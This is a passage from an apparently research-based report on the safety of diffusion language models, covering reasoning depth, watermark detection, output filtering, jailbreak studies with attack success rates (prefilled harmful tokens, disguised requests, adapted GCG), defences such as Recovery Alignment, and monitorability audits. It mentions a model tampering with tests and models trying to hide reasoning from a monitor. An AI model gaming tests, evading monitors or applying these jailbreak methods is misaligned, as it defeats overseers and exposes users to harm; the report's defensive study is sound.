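By this rule, LLaDA and Dream, another masked diffusion model, have low depth because they pass only tokens from step to step. DiffusionGemma has high depth because it also passes vectors. The rule doesn't depend on whether researchers can translate those vectors into words. Engels and colleagues argue that researchers largely can in DiffusionGemma, though they say the argument isn't conclusive. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such work but predict that it will become less effective as models grow.

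The two positions are compatible. A developer can apply the Redwood rule before training, when there is no model to examine and the only safe assumption about a design like DiffusionGemma's is the high figure. The low figure needs evidence from the trained model, and a new version trained differently would need new evidence.

Sheffield and colleagues also doubt that their rule is strict enough for models like LLaDA. They suspect that drafts will often look garbled and that a model which revises many tokens at once will reason in ways that are hard to follow. They considered requiring a readable state to contain only a few new tokens, which would have given diffusion models in general a high depth, but did not include this in their main definition. Brown-Cohen and colleagues are similarly concerned that, while an autoregressive model's written reasoning often explains how it reached its answer,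 a series of drafts may not, even if each draft is readable. Two models can therefore have the same depth but differ in how easy they are to oversee.

### Room to compute, and its use

Depth limits how much hidden computation a model can do, but a model may use far less than that limit. If DiffusionGemma used much of the extra hidden computation available to it, it should do comparatively well when it has to answer without first writing out its reasoning. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* allows a rough check because it gives scores for both of the model's modes with written reasoning switched off. Diffusion mode scored lower than the other mode on 18 of the 20 benchmarks, tied on one, and scored higher only on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, by 60.6 to 58.3.

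These scores give no sign of a large hidden advantage, but they don't rule out a small one. On the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, diffusion mode trailed by 15.1 points with written reasoning and by 6.7 without it. Hidden computation could explain the narrower gap, but so could a tendency to make more mistakes in long texts, which would hurt diffusion mode most when it writes out its reasoning. Switching reasoning off also doesn't stop the model from showing its working in the answer. With reasoning off, it wrote 829 tokens on average in diffusion mode across seven benchmarks. A better test would use problems that need many consecutive steps but allow only a very short answer. Engels and colleagues list experiments of this kind among the open questions.

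### The red-green watermark

The second calculation concerns provenance. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) introduced a watermark that many later designs build on. Before the model chooses a token, the watermarking program seeds a random number generator with a number computed from the preceding token. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a share γ of the tokens, and a red list with the rest. The program then raises the scores of the green tokens by a fixed amount, δ, so that the model picks them more often.

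Setting δ = 2 multiplies the probability of each green token relative to each red one by e², or about 7.4. If γ is 0.25 and every token in the vocabulary fits equally well, the chance of a green token rises from 25% to 71%. If only one token makes sense, as when "Obama" follows "Barack", the change has almost no effect. This protects the quality of the text, but predictable passages therefore carry little of the watermark.

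The detector doesn't need the language model. Anyone with the key can go through the text, rebuild the green list for each position from the token before it, and count the green tokens. A person who knows nothing of the lists will hit green about γ of the time. The test measures how far the count exceeds that expectation:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here g is the number of green tokens, T is the number of tokens in the text, and the square root is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation. Suppose a text has 200 tokens, 80 of them green, and γ = 0.25. Chance alone would give 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1. The surplus of 30 gives z ≈ 4.9. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging a text when z exceeds 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts. In this example, 75 green tokens would be enough to flag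 the text.

*On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes the general version, in which a window of one or more preceding tokens determines the list. The same context recurs less often with a longer window, so a human writer who keeps repeating a phrase that happens to be green is less likely to build up a high score. Detectors can also avoid this problem by counting each repeated phrase only once.

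### When the preceding tokens are missing

An autoregressive model always has the preceding tokens when it chooses the next one, but a diffusion model may choose a token before those to its left exist. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues, 2025) explains that the watermarking program then can't work out which tokens are green, so it can't favour them. The simplest adaptation is to watermark a token only if its full context is already in place.

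A short calculation shows how often that happens. Assume that the model fills in one token at a time in a completely random order, and that the green list depends on the k preceding tokens. Consider one token together with those k neighbours. All of the neighbours are in place only if the token itself comes last among the k + 1. Each member of the group is equally likely to come last, so

P(full context available) = 1 / (k + 1)

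With a one-token context (k = 1), half of the tokens can receive the watermark, and with a two-token context (k = 2), a third can. The rest are green only at the chance rate. If a share c of the tokens receives the watermark, the surplus of green tokens falls to c times its former size. The standard deviation in the test stays the same, so the score z falls by the same factor. Because z grows with the square root of the text's length, the detector needs 1/c² times as much text to reach the same score, which is four times as much for k = 1 and nine times for k = 2.

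The table continues the example above, with γ = 0.25 and a watermark that makes 80 of 200 tokens green when it is applied to all 200.

| Order and context | Share of tokens watermarked | Expected green tokens in 200 | z | Tokens needed for z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right, any k | 1 | 80 | 4.9 | about 130 |
| Random, k = 1 | 1/2 | 65 | 2.4 | about 530 |
| Random, k = 2 | 1/3 | 60 | 1.6 | about 1,200 |
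| Random, k = 4 | 1/5 | 56 | 1.0 | about 3,300 |

The old detector easily identifies a 200-token text from an autoregressive model but usually misses one from a diffusion model. A platform that used it on diffusion text wouldn't falsely accuse more human writers, because the false positive rate depends only on how often people choose green tokens by chance.

The assumption of random order fits some experiments closely. In their main tests of LLaDA, Gloaguen and colleagues had the model complete blocks of 25 tokens from left to right, revealing one token per step in random order within each block. The blocks raise the expected share slightly, from 50% to 52% for k = 1, because the left neighbour of each block's first token is always already revealed.

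However, LLaDA usually fills in the words it is most confident about first, rather than working in random order. *DMark* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) found that 67% of LLaDA's tokens had their left neighbour already in place when they were generated. Random order within the paper's 32-token blocks would have given about 52%, so LLaDA evidently tends to work from left to right even though its design doesn't require it. At 67%, the detector in the example would need about 300 tokens to reach z = 4, still more than twice as many as it needs for autoregressive text.

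Parallel generation slightly worsens the problem, because tokens chosen in the same step can't serve as context for each other. If a model reveals tokens at random in S steps of equal size, the chance that a token's left neighbour was revealed in an earlier step is (S − 1)/(2S), which is 46% for 12 steps and zero for a single step. In DiffusionGemma, every position always holds some token, but that token may be random noise or a guess that the model later replaces. A green list based on such a token would differ from the one that the detector rebuilds from the finished text.

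Detection depends on more than the share of watermarked tokens. Under the formula, a two-token context should work less well than a one-token context. But when Gloaguen and colleagues used the simple adaptation on LLaDA, they detected 63% of texts with one token of context and 83% with two, at a threshold meant to flag 1% of unmarked texts. They also raised δ from 4 to 5 for the longer context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of context length, but it does show that the formula alone is a poor guide to detection rates.

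Setting k to zero, so that every position uses the same green list, avoids the problem because the order of generation no longer matters. But the test becomes unreliable, since some lists contain many common words. Gloaguen and colleagues tried 100 different keys on 10,000 unmarked news-style texts, with the detector set to flag 1%. With a fixed list, the detector flagged 17% under the worst key, compared with 1.7% for a one-token context and 1.1% for a two-token context. Watermarks designed for diffusion models take other approaches, such as predicting the missing neighbours. The calculation therefore predicts that an unmodified watermark will weaken, but it can't show how much of the loss a new design can recover.

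### When a filter can check the output

With an autoregressive model, a safety filter can start checking the answer as soon as the first words appear, because they will not change, and can stop the answer mid-sentence. With DiffusionGemma, any token can change until the canvas is finished, so a filter that reads the drafts may flag a passage that the model later replaces, or approve a draft before the dangerous words appear. Basic masked diffusion doesn't revise its tokens, but its drafts have gaps, and a missing word can change what a sentence means.

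The obvious solution is to wait for the finished canvas. At about 1,500 tokens a second, DiffusionGemma's average speed on one NVIDIA H100 chip, a canvas of 256 tokens takes

256 / 1,500 ≈ 0.17 seconds

The time per step gives nearly the same answer. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* puts one denoising step at 13.56 milliseconds, so 12 steps take 0.16 seconds. A canvas that needs all 48 steps takes 0.65 seconds.

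On the same chip, Gemma 4 produces 204 tokens a second, or 303 with a technique that drafts several tokens ahead and then verifies them, so it takes 0.84 to 1.25 seconds to write 256 tokens. In the time DiffusionGemma takes to finish a typical canvas, Gemma 4 writes 35 to 52 tokens. An autoregressive service can show its first word sooner, but a user who wants a whole paragraph will usually get it earlier from the diffusion model, even if the diffusion service holds back each canvas until it is complete.

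Waiting for a full canvas may make the filter more effective, which could slightly lower the risk that users see harmful text. A service that shows autoregressive text as it is generated may display the start of a harmful answer before the filter has enough text to detect it. A service that holds back each canvas shows none of it until the filter has checked the whole canvas, which is up to 256 tokens. An autoregressive service could hold back its text in the same way, but the delay would be five to seven times as long.

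The filter also takes time to run. To keep up with DiffusionGemma, it has to read about 1,500 tokens a second, although it can check one canvas while the model generates the next. Reading the drafts as well would take far more computation. Twelve drafts of 256 tokens come to 3,072 tokens per canvas, not counting the alternatives the model considered at each position. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that examining the model's predictions at every step would greatly increase the computation needed for monitoring.

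These timings apply to a single user on a fast chip. When a service handles many requests at once, each canvas takes longer, and from around 32 simultaneous requests the autoregressive model produces more text in total. Larger canvases would also take longer. At the same speed, a canvas of 2,048 tokens would take about 1.4 seconds, which users would notice. Developers might then display drafts while the model is still revising them, and users could read harmful text before the filter had a finished version to check.

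## Experiments on whether diffusion models refuse harmful requests

A refusal stops a model from producing harmful text, whereas a filter blocks the text after the model has produced it. Researchers test refusals with jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a harmful answer from a model despite its safety training. Most known jailbreaks target autoregressive models, so a diffusion model might resist those and still be vulnerable to others.

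### Why the method could help or hurt

*Where to Start Alignment?* (Xie, Song and Luo, 2026) describes attackers and defenders as competing to control the first few tokens of an autoregressive model's answer. Attackers try to get the model to start by agreeing to the request, and defenders try to get it to start by refusing.

LLaDA's sampler keeps only some of the predictions from each step, so it can discard a harmful prediction before it enters the draft, which would make the model safer. But a harmful token that the sampler keeps stays in place and influences the blanks on both sides. In a refusal that Xie and colleagues show, LLaDA first writes "sorry" as the third word and then adds "I am" before it. A harmful word in the same position could push the rest of the answer toward complying with the request.

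When diffusion models refuse, they usually do so early. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked two typical refusal words in the masked diffusion models LLaDA and Dream. These words most often became the top prediction within the first 8% of denoising steps and the first 8% of positions. An ordinary refusal from a diffusion model thus looks much like one from an autoregressive model, in that both are decided at the start of the answer.

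### Attacks designed for autoregressive models

He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safer by Diffusion, Broken by Context* that diffusion makes models more resistant to existing jailbreaks. They tested Dream, LLaDA and its successor LLaDA-1.5 on two standard sets of harmful requests, JailbreakBench (100 requests) and HarmBench (400 requests). The table gives the attack success rates for direct requests and for three automated attacks that work on autoregressive models. Each cell lists the JailbreakBench result first, then HarmBench.

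| Attack | LLaDA | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (direct request) | 15% / 22% | 10% / 20% | 0% / 1% |
| PAIR | 18% / 33% | 16% / 35% | 8% / 2% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 12% / 8% | 16% / 11% | 5% / 1% |
| ReNeLLM | 63% / 44% | 64% / 46% | 11% / 6% |

On HarmBench, the attacks succeeded more often against the autoregressive GPT-4o than against any of the three diffusion models. However, disguising a harmful request as part of a larger harmless task overcame the diffusion models' resistance for up to 87% of JailbreakBench requests and for 5 of 10 requests to Gemini Diffusion.

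Many of the low success rates do not come from refusals. He and colleagues also report a cruder keyword measure, which normally counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no stock phrase of refusal. For AutoDAN-Turbo against LLaDA on JailbreakBench, this measure gives 66%, while the automatic evaluator in the table gives 12%. So at least 54 of the 100 answers neither refused in the usual words nor counted as harmful. They may have been evasive, irrelevant or garbled. The attack also did slightly worse than asking directly, as one would expect if LLaDA had trouble following the elaborate prompts. GPT-4o is much more capable, so it may give more harmful answers partly because it understands such prompts better.

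He and colleagues also tried GCG, an attack that requires access to the model's parameters. It succeeded on 16% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA-1.5, compared with about 50% in an earlier study of the autoregressive Llama-3-8B. To make the comparison fairer, they had LLaDA-1.5 generate its answers only from left to right, so flexible generation order cannot explain the lower rate, although other features of diffusion still could.

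The gap may also be due more to the attack than to the model. *Toward Safer Diffusion Language Models* (Yamabe and Sakuma, 2025) tested two versions of GCG against LLaDA-1.5 on the same 100 requests. A straightforward conversion succeeded 12.5% of the time, and a version better suited to diffusion succeeded 49.5%. The second rate is about the same as the one for Llama-3-8B, though the studies used different methods. If an old attack fails, that is therefore only weak evidence of lower risk, because attackers can adapt.

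### The stepwise explanation

He and colleagues explain the resistance they observed by a gradual suppression of unsafe text. They define a draft's distance from safety as the probability that it is unsafe:

Dₜ = 1 − P(the draft at step t is safe)

Steps count down from T, the blank draft, to 0, the finished answer. The explanation assumes that each step shrinks the distance by at least a factor αₜ, which is below 1:

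Dₜ₋₁ ≤ αₜ · Dₜ

If an attack raises the distance to δ when t steps remain, the finished answer is unsafe with a probability of at most

D₀ ≤ δ · α₁ · α₂ · … · αₜ

With 32 steps left and every α equal to 0.9, the product is 0.03, so even a draft that was certain to be unsafe would end up safe 97% of the time. With every α equal to 0.99, the product is 0.72, and the same draft would end up safe only 28% of the time. The protection therefore depends heavily on the size of α, which the theory does not predict.

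He and colleagues estimated the distance by repeatedly sampling full answers at each step and counting those that contained a phrase from a list of safe expressions. Under GCG, the estimated distance for LLaDA-1.5 fell during denoising. In the trajectories they examined, early predictions sometimes contained agreement that later ones replaced with a refusal. For the disguised requests, the distance stayed high throughout.

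These measurements describe the pattern but don't establish its cause. He and colleagues estimate each α as the ratio of one distance to the one before it. When they multiply the ratios together, the intermediate distances cancel:

(D₃₁ / D₃₂) · (D₃₀ / D₃₁) · … · (D₀ / D₁) = D₀ / D₃₂

The product depends only on how the end of the process compares with the beginning, so it will be lower for attacks that end in refusals than for those that don't, whatever the reason. Part of the fall may come from drafts becoming more coherent, since a model that predicts all its words at once is less likely to produce a complete refusal phrase. A similar curve for an autoregressive model would help show whether the pattern is specific to diffusion models.

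In *Step-Wise Refusal Dynamics in Autoregressive and Diffusion Language Models*, Rahimi, Hirshel and colleagues (2026) compare refusal step by step under autoregressive and diffusion sampling. They conclude that the sampling method plays a central role in safety, distinct from what the model has learned. They also track refusal in the model's internal activations. In some harmful answers, they find an incomplete recovery, in which the activations move back towards refusal but the text shows no sign of it.

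Rahimi and colleagues used this signal to build a jailbreak detector that also works on unfamiliar attacks and adds less than a hundredth as much computation as existing defences. Their conclusion supports the view that sampling itself matters. But their abstract doesn't give the size or direction of the effect, so we can't tell from it which method is safer.

### When part of the draft is already harmful

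Suppression is only useful if the model can recover once part of a harmful answer has appeared, and Yamabe and Sakuma found that LLaDA often can't. They had it complete 128-token answers that already contained tokens from a harmful answer. One such token raised the attack success rate on JailbreakBench from 2% to 17%, and 16 raised it to 89%.

They trace the weakness to safety training, which normally starts from a completely blank answer. The model learns to refuse from there, and its refusals rarely pass through a partly harmful draft, so it gets no practice in recovering from one. In symbols, for a harmful request q,

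P(harmful answer | q, partly harmful draft) > P(harmful answer | q, blank draft)

Training lowers the probability on the right, but nothing guarantees that the one on the left will fall with it.

Someone who runs an open-weight model can change its drafts, while a user of a hosted service normally can't. But Yamabe and Sakuma also showed that an attacker can exploit the weakness through the wording of the request alone. Their adaptation of GCG to diffusion models raised the attack success rate against LLaDA from 2% to 58% this way, though it needs the model's parameters to find the wording.

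Autoregressive models have a similar weakness, since a few words of agreement at the start of an answer can suppress a later refusal. Yamabe and Sakuma's main experiments cover only diffusion models, so they don't show that diffusion makes the problem worse. But in a diffusion model, unlike an autoregressive one, harmful tokens anywhere in the answer can affect its beginning.

It is unclear how much the phrase's position matters. Wang and colleagues placed the same short phrase of agreement at different points in the blank answer. On StrongREJECT, another set of harmful requests, LLaDA's attack success rate rose from 1.3% to 93.9% when the phrase came at the start and to 29.7% when it came three-quarters of the way through. Dream's rate rose from 1.9% to 74.1% and 5.1% at the same positions. In a version of LLaDA without safety training, a phrase of refusal cut the rate from 86.3% to 7.7%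 when placed at the start and to 41.9% when placed near the end.

Xie and colleagues also tested LLaDA and found that harmful answers became more common as the phrase moved away from the start. They concluded that the middle of an answer matters more for safety than the beginning. But they used phrases of agreement at the start and phrases that continue a set of instructions in the middle, so the wording may explain the difference. Wang and colleagues kept the wording fixed, so their result is better evidence of the effect of position.

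The middle of an answer may also be hard for attackers to control. When Xie and colleagues used GCG to make LLaDA produce chosen phrases, the attack succeeded 33% of the time at the start of the answer but only 2% at the thirtieth token. They attribute this to LLaDA filling in text roughly from left to right, as do Dream and MMaDA, a diffusion model for text and images. If they are right, part of the protection comes from these models behaving more like autoregressive models than their design requires.

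### Refusals that get lost

Harmful answers from diffusion models often begin with a sign of refusal. Wang and colleagues listed words that the safety-trained versions of LLaDA and Dream tend to predict in response to harmful requests. They then checked whether any of these words became the top prediction in the first 16 positions.

| Model and outcome | Answers with a refusal word as leading prediction | Answers in which the sampler kept one | Average persistence, in steps |
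|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, harmful | 98% | 4.1% | 7.4 |
| LLaDA, safe | 100% | 98% | 21.3 |
| Dream, harmful | 96% | 2% | 4.9 |
| Dream, safe | 100% | 100% | 18.8 |

Persistence is the longest unbroken run of steps in which the combined probability of refusal words stays above a threshold. In harmful answers, this probability usually fell before the sampler acted on it. This fits the view that the process that discards a harmful prediction in diffusion can also discard a refusal.

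The figures of 96% and 98% probably overstate how close the models came to refusing. Dream's list includes "information" and "really", which are common in ordinary answers. Wang and colleagues removed words that also appeared in harmless answers, but they checked this on programming problems, which contain little ordinary prose. The gap in persistence between safe and harmful answers is stronger evidence, because the same list applies to both.

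The timing of a refusal also matters. Wang and colleagues made the sampler keep a single refusal word as soon as it became the leading prediction. This made versions of the models without safety training safer if it happened in the first few steps, but made little difference after step 8. A late refusal has to fit into an answer whose content the earlier tokens have largely decided.

### Training models to recover

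Yamabe and Sakuma propose a remedy called Recovery Alignment. During training, they give the model partly harmful drafts and use a separate reward model to score how safe and useful the completed answers are. The drafts start mostly blank and contain more harmful text as training proceeds. To test whether the drafts matter, they also ran the same training from blank answers. The table shows LLaDA's attack success rate on JailbreakBench, averaged over three runs.

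| Harmful tokens in the draft, out of 128 | Original LLaDA | Same training, blank drafts | Recovery Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| 4 | 44.0% | 22.0% | 1.3% |
| 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |

With 16 harmful tokens, training from blank drafts lowered the rate by 12 percentage points, and Recovery Alignment lowered it by 80. The two forms of training differ only in their starting drafts, so this gap is good evidence for Yamabe and Sakuma's explanation. Recovery Alignment worked less well on MMaDA, where it lowered the rate with 16 harmful tokens from 98% to 34%.

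Recovery Alignment also helped against ordinary jailbreaks that only change the request. On LLaDA, it cut PAIR's success rate from 44% to 10%, and that of Crescendo, an attack spread over several turns of conversation, from 81% to 45%. ReNeLLM still succeeded 72% of the time, down from 93%. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest that the model can't recover when the wording of its answer gives no hint of harm.

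Capability changed little overall. LLaDA's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 52.2 to 52.6, although its score on the HumanEval programming test fell from 22.0 to 17.1, which is eight fewer correct solutions out of 164. LLaDA-1.5 lost 2.4 points on the same test. These benchmarks don't measure whether the model has become more likely to refuse harmless requests.

Xie and colleagues train LLaDA to refuse in the middle of its answer, between the 20th and 60th tokens. The refusal includes a marker that ends the text, so an answer that starts harmfully should at least be short. Training on 3,000 harmful questions took about 12 minutes on two data-centre chips. Across eight attacks and two sets of requests, attack success rates fell from 57–80% to 2–15%. The same training applied to the opening words left the rates at 22–36%, so the position of the refusal seems to matter.

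The model lost 1.5 points on a test of school mathematics and 2.4 on HumanEval. The defence was weakest against attacks that hide the purpose of a request in a story. Xie and colleagues suspect that the training questions contained too few disguised requests.

Yamabe and Sakuma tested this defence and found much smaller gains. PAIR's success rate against LLaDA fell from 44% to 27%, and ReNeLLM's from 93% to 78%. With 16 harmful tokens already in the draft, the attack success rate fell only from 89% to 80%. They used different attacks from the original study, and a defence often does worse in a rival group's tests, so its true effect may lie between the two sets of results. Still, their results suggest that strengthening one part of the answer does not teach the model to recover in general.

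In *A2D*, Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026) teach the model to produce an end-of-text marker at any position where harmful content arises, by training it on answers with blanks scattered at random. This cut the success rate of one attack designed for diffusion models from over 80% to 1.3% on LLaDA and to zero on Dream.

### Changing how the model samples

Other defences change which predictions the sampler keeps, without changing the model's parameters. Wang and colleagues based one on their findings about lost refusals. If a refusal word stays prominent for three steps in a row and outweighs signs of agreement, the sampler keeps it immediately.

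On direct HarmBench requests, the method reduced LLaDA's attack success rate from 28.8% to 23.3% and Dream's from 10.0% to 5.3%. For requests combined with an attack designed for diffusion models, the rate fell from 40.5% to 34.0% for LLaDA and from 26.5% to 12.8% for Dream. Scores on school mathematics and news classification dropped by at most half a point. Most of LLaDA's failures remained, because the method can only preserve a refusal that is already fairly strong, and in harmful answers the refusal is usually weak.

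*DiffuGuard* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2025) identifies a harmful bias in the standard rule of keeping the most confident predictions. It also finds that the safety of the tokens chosen early has a decisive influence on the final answer, which agrees with the results on partly harmful drafts. The proposed defence, which needs no further training, adds some randomness to the early choices, then checks blocks of text for signs of danger and repairs those it flags. Across six attacks and four diffusion models, it reduced the average attack success rate from 47.9% to 14.7%.

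Yusuf, Jiang and Park (2026), in *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models*, steer generation away from a collection of known unsafe texts. At each step, they compare the current draft with these texts and adjust the model's predictions:

safe prediction = M + β · (M − U)

M is the model's own prediction for a position, U is the average prediction from the unsafe texts that fit the draft, and β is larger when the draft is more similar to the collection. For example, if M is 0.30 for a dangerous word, U is 0.80, and β is 0.5, the adjusted probability is 0.30 + 0.5 × (0.30 − 0.80) = 0.05.

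Yusuf and colleagues report large reductions in unsafe text, reproduction of memorised text and successful jailbreaks, with little loss of fluency. Between 500 and 1,000 reference texts were enough for most of the benefit. They switch the correction off after the early steps because prolonged guidance can damage text quality. They also describe the method as steering towards "provably safe regions", but the proof assumes a perfect model and the exact value of β. In practice, they approximate β and tune its strength by hand, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The method also requires examples of the harm collected in advance.

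Diffusion may also allow harmful answers to be detected earlier. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues point out that a masked diffusion model computes internal states for every position of the answer before it fixes any token. They trained simple classifiers on these states in LLaDA to look for signs of a harmful answer. An autoregressive model has no such states for words it hasn't reached, although a classifier can still examine its internal states for the request.

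All these changes to sampling protect a hosted service better than an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads the model can go back to the standard sampler. Defences built into the parameters are harder to remove, but further training can weaken them.

### How far the experiments isolate the method

Safety training affects refusals far more than any difference that these studies attribute to diffusion. Wang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 86.3% on StrongREJECT for LLaDA before it was trained to follow instructions and 1.3% afterwards, with the same generation method. Yamabe and Sakuma found that MMaDA gave harmful answers to 80% of direct requests and LLaDA to 2%. Even among models with safety training, He and colleagues found that the ReNeLLM attack succeeded on 63% of JailbreakBench requests against LLaDA and 11% against Dream. Because diffusion models differ this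 much from one another, comparing LLaDA with GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B reveals little about diffusion itself.

The measurements also vary from study to study. For LLaDA's answers to direct JailbreakBench requests, Wang and colleagues report an attack success rate of 1%, Yamabe and Sakuma 2%, and He and colleagues 15%. For PAIR on the same model and requests, He and colleagues report 18% and Yamabe and Sakuma 44%. The studies used different automatic judges, and He and colleagues generated 128 tokens in 32 steps, while Yamabe and Sakuma used 128 steps. Either difference could change the results, as could the way each group ran the attack. Comparing a diffusion model's rate from one study with an autoregressive model's rate from another is therefore unreliable.

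A cleaner test would use the same parameters in both modes. The closest published comparison is between two GCG attacks on LLaDA-1.5, which succeeded 16% of the time when He and colleagues imposed a left-to-right order and 12.5% when Yamabe and Sakuma used a random order. With 100 requests, chance could explain that gap. The two groups also adapted the attack separately, and LLaDA-1.5 is still a diffusion model when it fills in blanks from left to right, because its network uses positions in both directions and it was not trained to work as an autoregressive model.

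The sampling defences hold the parameters fixed, so they show that sampling alone can change how often a model refuses. This agrees with the conclusion of Rahimi and colleagues. But researchers designed these samplers to favour safe answers, so the improvement does not show whether ordinary diffusion sampling is safer or more dangerous than ordinary autoregressive sampling.

DiffusionGemma and Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion would be better subjects for these experiments because they can generate text either autoregressively or by diffusion. DiffusionGemma can revise its draft, so it might replace harmful text that LLaDA would have to keep, but it might also replace a refusal that LLaDA would have kept. Google did not publish rates from its safety tests, so we can't tell from them which happens more often.

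The test would also have to be larger than most of those above. Researchers would need about 1,100 separate requests for each mode, compared with the 100 in JailbreakBench, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing an attack success rate of 2% from one of 4% at the usual 5% significance level.

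## An audit of whether a diffusion model's reasoning can be monitored

Refusal training doesn't help an overseer who wants to know how a model arrived at an answer that looks harmless. For example, a model asked to repair a program might tamper with the tests so that the program passes. The finished code may look fine, but the model often mentions the shortcut in the reasoning it writes beforehand, where a monitor can catch it.

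Monitoring a model's written reasoning works best when the task is too hard for the model to solve without writing anything down. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment in which two of Google's Gemini models had to solve a difficult science problem while making their reasoning appear to be about a different subject. Neither could evade the monitor without becoming significantly less accurate.

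Even in autoregressive models, written reasoning is an imperfect record of the computation behind an answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates monitorability from faithfulness, which is how accurately the reasoning reflects that computation. For example, a model might copy an answer from a hint and then invent a derivation for it. If the written reasoning mentions the hint, a monitor can still catch the copying.

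Engels and colleagues divide transparency into two parts when they compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4. Variable transparency is whether people can understand a snapshot of the model's computation. Algorithmic transparency is whether they can use such snapshots to reconstruct how the model reached its output.

### What passes between denoising steps

After each denoising step, DiffusionGemma passes on a draft of 256 tokens and a self-conditioning vector for each position. The vector is built from embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. It is the average of all the embeddings in the vocabulary, weighted by the probability that the model currently gives each token at that position:

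s = p₁ · e₁ + p₂ · e₂ + … + p_V · e_V

If the model gives "San" a probability of 0.6 and "New" 0.4, the vector is 0.6 · e(San) + 0.4 · e(New). A small network transforms this vector, and the model adds the result to the embedding of the draft's current token at that position.

The vectors matter most at positions where the model has not settled on a token. The draft holds only a random token there, so the vector alone carries the prediction forward. The vector can also carry much more information than a token, because it reflects graded weights across the whole vocabulary, while one token from a vocabulary of 262,144 conveys at most 18 bits. In principle, the model could use those weights for reasoning that never appears in any draft.

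There was also reason to expect the vectors to be readable, because each is a mixture of the embeddings of known tokens. If only a few tokens have significant weight in a mixture, an overseer can list them.

### Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens

Engels and colleagues tested how much of the mixture DiffusionGemma needs by removing most of it. In one version, they kept only the k most likely tokens, and in another, every token above a probability threshold. They left the probabilities of those tokens unchanged and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. They did this at every position and every step while the model worked on programming problems, competition mathematics and GPQA, with written reasoning switched on.

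Keeping only 8 tokens per position was enough to match the uncut model's performance, as was keeping only tokens with a probability above 0.03, which is at most 33 per position. The model therefore doesn't need the unlikely tokens on these tasks. This is the main evidence for treating the states between steps as readable, and so for the lower of the two estimates of DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth.

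Stricter cuts did lower the scores. The model may need the missing information, or the cut may put it in a state that never occurred in training. Engels and colleagues warned that spreading the leftover probability evenly gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, so the drop in scores may exaggerate how much it needs the missing information.

Other researchers repeated the experiment in a follow-up to the audit, and their results favour the second explanation. Under strict cuts, the model often repeated one token in a loop and never reached an answer. The researchers then doubled the maximum number of steps to 96, raised the temperature and cut the entropy budget from 0.1 to 0.02, so that the sampler accepted fewer tokens at a time. This prevented most of the loops, and a single token per position was then enough to preserve most of the performance.

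The audit and the follow-up describe different cuts, so the audit's finding of no loss in performance is consistent with the significant loss that the follow-up sets out to explain. Performance held up at 8 tokens and fell with fewer, and the follow-up shows that much of this fall came from the sampler. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* makes that explanation more plausible because it describes the same fault in an intermediate version with uncut vectors. When limited to 48 steps, that version often began reasoning soundly and then collapsed into repetition. The repetition made its predictions look certain, which triggered the rule for stopping early.

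The follow-up shows that DiffusionGemma can manage without the detail cut from the vectors, but the model may still use that detail at its normal settings. With 96 steps, it has twice as many chances to pass information through the draft, which may make up for the loss. The cuts also leave the probabilities of the surviving tokens intact, and the model might encode information in them that a list of words doesn't show.

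### What the surviving tokens are

A short list of tokens is only useful to an overseer if the tokens mean something. Engels and colleagues therefore ran DiffusionGemma on 800 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They let it write up to four canvases, with all 48 steps for each, and compared the surviving tokens at every step with the finished text. They sorted each token into the first category that fitted:

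- the token that ended up in that position
- a token that ended up within 10 positions of it
- a token similar in meaning to the final one, defined as one of its 50 nearest neighbours among the embeddings of a larger Gemma 4 model
- a token similar in meaning to one that ended up nearby
- anything else, which they counted as uninterpretable

With the probability threshold of 0.03, more than 85% of tokens fell into the first four categories, even in the earliest steps. Most of what passes between steps is therefore an early version of the finished text, which the overseer will see anyway. Among the 8 most likely tokens, many more were uninterpretable, particularly late in the process. By then the model usually gives one token almost all the probability, and the other seven are close to arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think the uninterpretable tokens are probably noise but can't rule out that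 they carry hidden reasoning.

The categories are broad, but tokens drawn evenly at random would rarely match, because a window of 21 positions with 50 neighbours for each token covers at most about 1,070 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary. Common tokens such as a comma or "the", however, will match something nearby in most English text, whatever their role in the computation. The classification also used ordinary chat, which is an easy case. It did not cover the benchmarks used for the cuts, although the tokens most worth checking are those that appear while the model works on a hard problem.

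### Comparing DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4

The most direct comparison used a public set of monitorability tests by Guan and colleagues. In most of them, the experimenter changes something in the prompt, checks whether the model's behaviour changes, and asks a monitor to detect the influence from the model's reasoning and answer. For example, a science question might include a hint pointing to one option. If the model switches to that option, a good monitor should detect the hint's influence. Other tests use problems that can only be solved in certain known ways, and the monitor has to find evidence of one of them.

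Engels and colleagues ran both models on 12 tasks, and six of them allowed a comparison.

| Task | What happens in it | Compared? |
|---|---|---|
| DAFT | Science and mathematics questions come with a hint | Yes |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions come with a hint | Yes |
| GPQA Encoded | The hint is in cipher | Yes |
| Scruples, suggest wrong | The user says the author of a moral anecdote is in the wrong | Yes |
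| Process AIME Math | The problem requires known mathematical theorems | Yes |
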